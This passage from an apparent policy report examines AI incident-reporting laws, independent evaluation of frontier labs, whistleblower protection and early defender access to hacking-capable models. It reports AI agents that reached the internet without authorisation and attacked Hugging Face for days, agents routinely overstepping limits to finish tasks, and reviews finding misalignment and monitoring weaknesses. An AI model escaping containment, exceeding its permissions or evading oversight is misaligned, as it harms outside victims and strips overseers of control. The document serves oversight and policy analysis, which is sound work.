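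So IFP is probably right about California too, though it states this more confidently than the law's wording justifies. The uncertainty is a serious defect because a company has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows if it must report. Yet a major purpose of the report is to help others answer those questions.

Even a mandatory report would have revealed little. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York will require companies to report the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If California's 15 days had started on July 20, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to send the state a report, which the public would not have seen. OpenAI's voluntary announcement on July 21 was public and came two weeks before that deadline.

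### The two federal bills

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fixes the most obvious problem with the state laws by not requiring harm in some cases. Under the bill, unauthorised access to a model's weights and "loss of control" are always critical safety incidents. Companies must report whether an incident involved internal use, so the bill clearly covers unreleased models.

However, the bill doesn't define loss of control. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control only when it cannot stop a model, and OpenAI began stopping its agents on the day it noticed them. On a broader reading, agents that attack another company for days without their developer's knowledge are out of control, even if the developer could have stopped them. The broader reading seems more natural. Under it, OpenAI could also have had to report much earlier. The 72 hours start when a developer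 has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so if the unauthorised internet access in late May counted, a report would have been due around the start of June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill covers a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Department of Commerce could raise this number but not lower it. At the rate of software progress that Chan and colleagues estimate, developers could match such a model nine months later with a quarter of the computing power. The bill could therefore miss increasingly capable models as research accelerates.

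The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the department designate the models that pose significant risks, based on their capabilities or other thresholds, instead of setting a fixed limit on computing power. IFP reads the bill as covering unreleased models. The bill doesn't state this outright, but the reading is sound because the duty falls on anyone who "develops or trains" a designated model. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, but attacks on outside companies would not qualify.

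This is the only one of the five rules that mentions automated AI research. A developer would have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, if the developer reasonably believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The word "unprompted" may defeat much of the rule's purpose, because researchers normally tell their agents what to work on, so a company could automate nearly all its research without meeting this condition. Congress could delete the word, but it would then need to set a measurable threshold for acceleration to avoid covering ordinary coding assistants.

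The bill also covers near misses, which would have become serious if not for luck or somebody else's actions. For example, if Hugging Face had stopped the agents at the first attempt, OpenAI could still have had something to report. Near misses are valuable because they reveal the same weaknesses as disasters but do much less harm.

The bill could also produce too many reports. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access, with no minimum severity. METR found that agents at the major companies routinely overstep their limits to finish hard tasks, so a literal reading could require a huge number of reports. The department would have to write guidelines that separate ordinary shortcuts from serious attempts, perhaps with minor cases collected in a quarterly summary.

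Both bills would make reports confidential, but they differ in what the government may do with them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar governments from using a report to regulate the company that sent it, or to take action against that company for anything except breaking the reporting rules. Agencies could still use the report to respond to a danger, and could pursue the company with evidence they found independently. The bar should make companies more candid, but a regulator could learn about a bad practice and be unable to act on it easily. The FRONTIER Act has no such bar in its reporting rules, and it would let state attorneys general receive the reports and sue companies that break the rules.

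The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers where catastrophic risk is concerned, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the main targets. On incidents alone, this would be a good trade, because the federal definition is broader and the deadline is much shorter than California's. But if a court or a future administration took the narrow view of loss of control, states could no longer require reports of the incidents that view excludes.

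Neither bill appears close to passing. LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in committee in early September and showed no progress on the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) beyond its referral to a committee in June.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties, but it's unclear whether it covers the attack. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so Küsters concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules.

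However, MLex (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world, and that nobody knows how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI did not mean to test its agents on Hugging Face, so a court could find that the exemption still holds. But it would be strange if a developer had to follow the rules when it tested a model on outside systems deliberately but not when it did so by accident.

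The other argument for applying the Act is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI described Sol separately from the unreleased model, and its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the whole incident was exempt. The Commission could also cite Stix and colleagues' finding that most such laws can be read to cover internal use.

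OpenAI has not relied on the exemption in every case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company sent the European Commission a report about the May incident. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to report "without undue delay". The company may have filed the report as a precaution, without accepting that the law required it.

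The Commission has moved gradually towards a formal case. By July 31, it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On August 2, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Constantin reported in October that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

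Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December, though the decision could slip to January. As of December 6, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then bring a case without proving that either company missed a reporting deadline, but the companies could still invoke the research exemption.

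The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, notes that it can also fine a company for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of a model. These powers may be more useful than the reporting duty, since they let the Commission ask for details that a short incident report leaves out.

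If the exemption does cover escapes from internal tests, the law won't require companies to report many of the incidents most relevant to automated research, which relies heavily on unreleased models. The EU could fix this by applying the reporting duty to any model that affects systems outside the company, whether or not it is on the market. Ordinary research would stay exempt, and companies would have another reason to contain their models properly.

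### Public or confidential reports

IFP generally prefers public disclosure, except for information sensitive enough to go only to the government. The Hugging Face attack supports this preference. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, quickly identified the important unanswered questions. Hugging Face's public notice also appeared four days before OpenAI worked out what its agents had done, and may have helped it do so.

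Companies that disclose incidents also suffer from the publicity. The EU investigations would target two companies that disclosed their incidents, while any competitor that kept quiet about a similar one has avoided scrutiny. In the US, Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. Investigators have good reason to want answers, but other companies will notice what happened to those that came forward. Timothy Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reports and leave everyone less informed.

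A mandatory rule solves part of this problem by making it illegal to stay silent, which is otherwise the safer choice for companies. The rule works only if companies think they might get caught. Victims sometimes notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, but outsiders are unlikely to notice an agent that misbehaves entirely within a company's own research systems. Regulators would have to learn of those incidents through audits and from employees, whom whistleblower laws partly protect.

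Confidential reports can include much more detail, such as unfixed flaws, but they may go unused. California must restrict companies' reports on the internal use of their models to people with a specific need to know, and Arnold and Llerena criticise state restrictions that could keep such information from the federal agencies best placed to act on it. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress and the president anonymised totals once a year, starting by 2028. This is far too slow for developers to learn from one another when a new generation of models can arrive within months.

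Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants to require companies to publish complete records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Readers could use these records to answer many of the questions that a company can avoid in a summary. But publication would also give attackers a detailed guide and could expose victims' private data. Giving the full records to a government body or an independent investigator instead would preserve most of their value with much less risk.

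Reporting in stages is probably best. The company would tell its victims at once, send the government a confidential notice within about three days, publish a short description soon after, and publish a full account once the flaws were fixed. OpenAI came fairly close to this after July 19, with an announcement in two days and a technical report in just over five weeks, so the timetable seems achievable. But neither federal bill's reporting rules would require a company to warn the people its agents had attacked, which is the most urgent step and probably the least controversial to add.

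## Independent reviewers, government evaluators and employees who raise concerns

A frontier company writes its own risk reports, decides when it has crossed its thresholds and usually provides the first account of its incidents. To check any of this, the public has to rely on people with access to internal information, such as independent reviewers, government evaluators and employees, who all currently depend heavily on the company's goodwill.

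### How a review works

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, includes a dated account of the review process. Anthropic had argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. On March 6, Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring of whether AI research was speeding up, and the questions from its staff survey. METR could also use what it had learned in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, when it was shown five passages that were missing from the public version.

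METR and Anthropic discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. One version assessed the report as it stood, and the other accounted for corrections Anthropic planned to make.

METR rates each major claim separately on whether the company gave enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agrees, so it can accept a conclusion while rejecting the company's case for it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

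The weakest part of Anthropic's case was a survey of 16 employees. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it even if each thought the chance was 40%.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five was the employee whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds. But contacting only the people whose answers suggested danger can only shift the results toward finding less danger.

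Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, could veto its publication, but it did neither. METR was allowed to tell people throughout that the review was under way. This weakened the veto, because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### The October review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Anthropic had rated this risk as low for the models it had in July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out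 misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Such reassurance goes out of date quickly. The review came out on October 20, about three months after the date of Anthropic's assessment. At the doubling time METR reported in November, the length of the tasks the best models can complete would have grown by roughly 85% over that time.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These led them to think Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

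Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model may well find mistakes in an argument, but it can't provide independent assurance about its own alignment.

### What deeper access changed

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The journalist 春夏冬 reports that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic gave them company hardware and office space, and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

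METR's two November reports, on Anthropic's research speed-up and on the automated research section of its August report, came out of a high-access assessment. Their terms differed considerably from those of the earlier reviews:

| | May review | October review | November reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The public report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews with staff |
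| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What could it redact? | Sensitive information | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| What did it redact? | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed-up |

METR learned far more in the autumn than in the spring, but could publish a smaller share of it. The last row doesn't necessarily show that Anthropic became more secretive as it gave METR more access, because a reviewer who has seen few secrets can't reveal many, and a company can easily leave that review unchanged.

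The most valuable term in the new arrangement may be METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether a conclusion relied on evidence they couldn't examine. But the agreement still lets Anthropic decide what to redact. A better agreement would list the kinds of information a company may remove and let someone outside both organisations settle disputes.

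*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that reviewers should publish the evidence behind their verdicts, even when those verdicts are trustworthy. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. A reviewer therefore has to make many scientific judgements, and other scientists need the evidence to check them. Cotra also wants outsiders to be able to evaluate the reviewers, including those at METR, where she works. If reviewers publish only their conclusions, a company can choose a friendly or incompetent reviewer without anyone noticing.

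Publication would also help rival companies improve their safety practices, because legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately. The public gains when competitors copy a company's better way of monitoring its agents, but may not gain when they copy a faster way to train models. Evidence about safeguards should therefore be public by default, except for details that would help someone defeat them.

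Giving reviewers more access also gives attackers another target. METR, which has worked with several competing companies, disclosed two security incidents (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to some public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

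METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can check the team's work.

### Whether METR is independent enough

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't send its supervisor away. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

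Gyges' most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties.

METR takes donations instead of fees, but Gyges points out that AI companies let it use their models for free, which is worth a great deal even if METR would never resell that access. He also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme that received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges he can't prove it.

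METR's record is the best evidence of its independence. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish the May and October reviews, or to challenge the company's account of its own speed-up in November. But readers can't tell from the record whether METR softened any criticism to keep its access.

Some of the personal ties would be hard to avoid. METR's founder, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explained that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier companies, because assessing the companies' safety arguments requires up-to-date technical knowledge. These people will often know staff at the companies they review. METR could bar anyone with a close relationship at a company from reviewing it, but it has so few employees that some reviews might then lack expertise.

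Using several evaluators would reduce the public's dependence on METR. Anthropic is already working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. But if Anthropic chooses all its evaluators, it can give the most work to the least demanding ones.

There is good evidence from pollution audits that the way reviewers are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had normally chosen and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. They reported more truthfully, and the factories then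 polluted less. Evaluators' work would be harder to check in AI, because assessing an AI company is much harder than measuring smoke. But AI companies could still pay into a common fund while someone else assigned the evaluators.

### Government evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious body to assign independent reviewers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. CAISI evaluates models, develops voluntary guidance, and has been gathering information on how to monitor and control AI agents. But testing individual models reveals little about how a company runs its research, and voluntary agreements let the company control what evaluators see.

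IFP wants Congress to give CAISI $84 million a year and has recommended a staff of 184. It considers this budget a minimum, because planning and managing a response to fully automated research would probably require much more. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested a budget of $50–100 million.

IFP cares even more about what CAISI could do with the money. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, organise a group of outside evaluators, and place staff inside frontier companies to learn about major research projects, the internal use of models and each company's attitude to risk. Sending six people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, to each of the seven leading US companies that IFP names would take 42 staff. That is nearly a quarter of the proposed total, so the plan looks feasible but would leave CAISI few people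 to spare.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. The operator has to give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, an arrangement close to what Anthropic has offered METR. The inspectors watch daily operations, follow up on problems and report to the Commission.

The inspectors' power comes from the law. An operator can't withdraw their access after a critical report, and the Commission can order a plant to shut down. The Commission also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, to prevent them from becoming too close to the staff. Operators pay for most of the Commission's budget through compulsory fees, but this doesn't give them control over their oversight, because they can't choose their inspectors or refuse to pay when they dislike the findings.

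The comparison also weakens Gyges' objection about numbers. A plant with hundreds of workers usually has only a few resident inspectors, who check a sample of the work and call in specialists when needed. A small team can be effective if it chooses what to examine and has the support of a larger organisation.

Nuclear inspectors can compare what they see with detailed technical standards, but Cotra argues that no such standards yet exist for loss of control over AI. An official inside OpenAI or Anthropic would often have no rule to enforce, so the main job at first would be to collect the evidence needed to write one. That work is still worth doing, especially because officials could see trade secrets that a company won't let METR publish. Companies would have some protection, since federal employees who leak trade secrets can face criminal penalties.

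The larger difficulty is that IFP would have CAISI evaluate companies while also advising them and signing contracts to support their safety and security research. CAISI is also part of the Department of Commerce, whose mission includes promoting American industry. In 1974, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CAISI could reduce the same conflict by separating the staff who inspect a company from those who fund or advise it.

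Government officials also have their own interests. A model that is good at hacking is valuable to intelligence agencies, and an administration might be lenient with a company that supplies one. This is a good reason to keep independent reviewers as well as government evaluators. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring evaluations by accredited private auditors or government bodies, and spending public money on independent measurement. The main weakness of METR's current position is that it works at Anthropic by invitation, and compulsory evaluations would remove that weakness.

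### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

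This condition rules out the crudest kind of bribery, but an evaluator would still know that it might lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report. Evaluators also wouldn't need a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). So anyone could set up as a lenient evaluator, unless the department had the power to refuse or remove them.

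The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government would have to prove its case in court. An evaluator that discovered such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. If the danger is imminent, counting from discovery would make far more sense.

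The most important word in Anthropic's draft is "imminent". The risks of automated research would probably build up over months as people lost the ability to check the work, with no clear point at which disaster became imminent. In its October review, METR found that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out misalignment, which is a serious weakness but far from proof that a catastrophe is about to happen. A nuclear operator has to show that its plant is safe before it gets a licence to run it, but Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove danger while the company held most of the evidence.

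Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that passing it could prevent stronger laws later. He also thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. That could happen if the bill's new court process replaced the government's existing powers, but the bill would add something useful if officials could still use those powers.

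Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He isn't sure that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the draft reflected proposals the company had promoted openly since June, and called them "sensible policies". According to Stanciuc, Anthropic also acknowledged that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A rewrite could answer part of Mowshowitz's objection, but it wouldn't change the standard for blocking a model.

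One reasonable argument for a high standard is that if officials could block models on weak evidence, they might delay useful products, punish companies they disliked or keep the best models for themselves. The draft could guard against this and still allow earlier action by letting the government order smaller, temporary measures on less evidence, such as making a company pause one internal use of a model while evaluators investigate.

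### Employees who raise concerns

Inspectors and reviewers can examine only what they know to ask about. Employees may notice that a test was badly designed, that managers ignored an alarm or that a report left something out. But they can lose their jobs for telling anyone, so the public will benefit from what they know only if the law protects them.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns. IFP notes that the act could apply to automated research if an employee reasonably believes that the work creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. Its special protections cover people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer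 who discovers a danger outside their own job may have to rely on more general employment law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would extend protection across the country, covering reports of security vulnerabilities, legal violations and dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Including dangers is important because much of what could go wrong in automated research isn't illegal, and a company that automates its research recklessly may be violating only its own policy.

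OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

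The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

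Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the messages or documents in dispute. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share more than company policy allows because the reviewer needs the information, and the company might enforce that policy more strictly when the information is embarrassing. An investigator from outside OpenAI could read the material in confidence and report whether the researchers broke a clear rule and whether the company treated similar breaches the same way.

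Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53's special protections may not help them, because the law's list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add evaluators that have a confidentiality agreement with the company, since an employee who speaks to one isn't giving secrets to the public or a competitor.

The dismissals could also make outside reviews less reliable. The researchers fear OpenAI's communications about their case have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. METR's November assessment drew partly on staff interviews, which are much less useful if people worry that a frank answer could get them fired. Before a review begins, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing on which employees may speak to the evaluator, what they may share and how to handle a suspected breach. The evaluator should also have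 the right to disclose that someone it interviewed has since lost their job.

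## Giving defenders access to new capabilities first

Users can do harm with a model even if nobody steals it and it never misbehaves. A model that finds weaknesses in banking software is as useful to thieves as to the bank. Frontier companies have begun giving such models to defenders, the people who protect systems or the public, before releasing them more widely.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

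The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can seldom prevent a dangerous technology forever but can often influence which technologies arrive first. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea and recommends delaying technologies that increase risk or speeding up those that reduce it. A risk-reducing technology might make a dangerous one safer, protect people from its effects, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal.

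Hacking ability is an awkward case because the same model is both the threat and the protection. A developer can't hold back one and speed up the other, so it has to control who uses the model first. This usually takes five steps:

1. The company discovers a dangerous ability before it releases the model.
2. It restricts the model to a small group.
3. It gives access to chosen defenders.
4. The defenders use the model to find weaknesses, and then fix them.
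5. The company widens access, usually with filters against misuse.

Only the fourth step makes anyone's software safer, and it is the step the company controls least.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use the model on their own software. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

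According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

It is less clear how much of this required a restricted model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Mozilla's results suggest a real improvement, though a team that searches harder will also find more flaws. Anthropic accepts that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but thinks they miss the most sophisticated ones. If attackers can already buy a model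 that finds most of the same flaws, restricting Mythos gave defenders a smaller advantage than it seems.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on June 2, from more than 15 countries and including organisations in power, water and health care. Within ten days, Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the general public, with filters against hacking that many users found too broad. By then, the first partners had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two months.

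### From finding to fixing

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May 22, the serious flaws had reached these stages:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found them and judged them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
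| Checkers confirmed they were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reports to maintainers without checking them first, because the maintainers had asked it to. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and about 1% of the possible serious flaws the model had flagged.

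If the unchecked findings are as accurate as the checked ones, about 3,900 of them are real and serious. Even if all 75 fixes came in the six weeks after Glasswing began, fixing 3,900 at that pace would take six years. The pace was likely to rise, because many maintainers had only recently received their reports. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But it acknowledges that maintainers are overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

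Schneier finds the low number of fixes suspicious. Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The usual 90 days for fixing those flaws ended in August, so a count taken after that would be a good test of the explanation.

Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This figure probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had finished patching, which would leave out the slowest. A patch also protects users only once they install it. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits about 45 days after a patch is available before publishing the details, to give users time to update, but some users still don't update in that time.

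Organisations can fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers. So paying more people to check reports and write patches might protect more software than giving the same volunteers a better model for finding flaws.

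### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, sorts users into tiers. According to CyberScoop, the standard GPT-5.5 was for general work, a second version for security professionals, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under tighter controls. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and two new access tiers. One, Daybreak Red, is for people with permission to attack a system to test it.

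Daybreak puts more emphasis on fixing flaws than Glasswing did at first. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that its scanning tool had checked more than 30,000 codebases by June. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had counted over 500,000 as fixed. These totals aren't comparable to Anthropic's 75, which includes only serious flaws in volunteers' projects. OpenAI left out the total number of findings, so readers can't calculate what share its users had fixed.

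A closer comparison is Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI pays security researchers to help open-source maintainers. The researchers check each flaw and each patch before the maintainer sees it. More than 30 projects had joined by June, including the programming languages Python and Go. An initial five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. Maintainers badly need the help. A study that OpenAI cites found that in 94% of widely used projects, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

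Good advice about which flaws to fix first can save defenders a lot of work. For example, OpenAI researchers used Daybreak Red to find two flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An attacker could combine them to escape one of the browser's protective barriers. Google has fixed one of the flaws, which should stop the attack because it needed both.

### The US government's early-access programme

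The US government also wants to use new models before the public does. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The tests are classified, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the government designed the process in private.

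Ten days later, the government used export controls to order that all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, be barred from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic had to turn both models off for everyone. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's filters, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that the flaws this revealed were minor and that other public models could find them too. The government's letter gave no details, so this account gives only the company's side.

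Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said this should not become "the long-term default". Fable 5 was available again worldwide by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

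In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now choosing which organisations could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of that report, cites two people familiar with the matter. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, since officials can influence who gets a model early without formally approving its release. But a company that has just had two models shut down by the government will probably treat a government request as an order.

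The shutdown also hurt defenders, who lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, though Anthropic's other models remained available. IFP argues that the government might not have needed to restrict Mythos if important systems had been more secure and defenders had been able to patch them quickly.

### How long the head start lasts

IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, and that AI hacking ability doubles about every five months. By the time rivals match a given model, the frontier has therefore advanced by a factor of

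$$2^{8/5} \approx 3.0$$

Edwards and Emberson's estimate for open models was only four months, which gives $2^{4/5}$, or about 1.7.

A threefold lead doesn't by itself protect defenders, because attackers don't need to match the newest model. A model as good as Mythos Preview would let them attack any system with an unfixed flaw that Mythos Preview could have found, so defenders have to install their fixes before rivals catch up. Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 45 days, so any flaw defenders find in about the last two months of the head start will be fixed too late.

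| Rivals' lag | Frontier's advance during the lag | Time to find flaws, if fixing takes two months | Frontier's advance in that time | Time to find flaws, if fixing takes five months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.0 times | 6 months | 2.3 times | 3 months |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2 months | 1.3 times | None |

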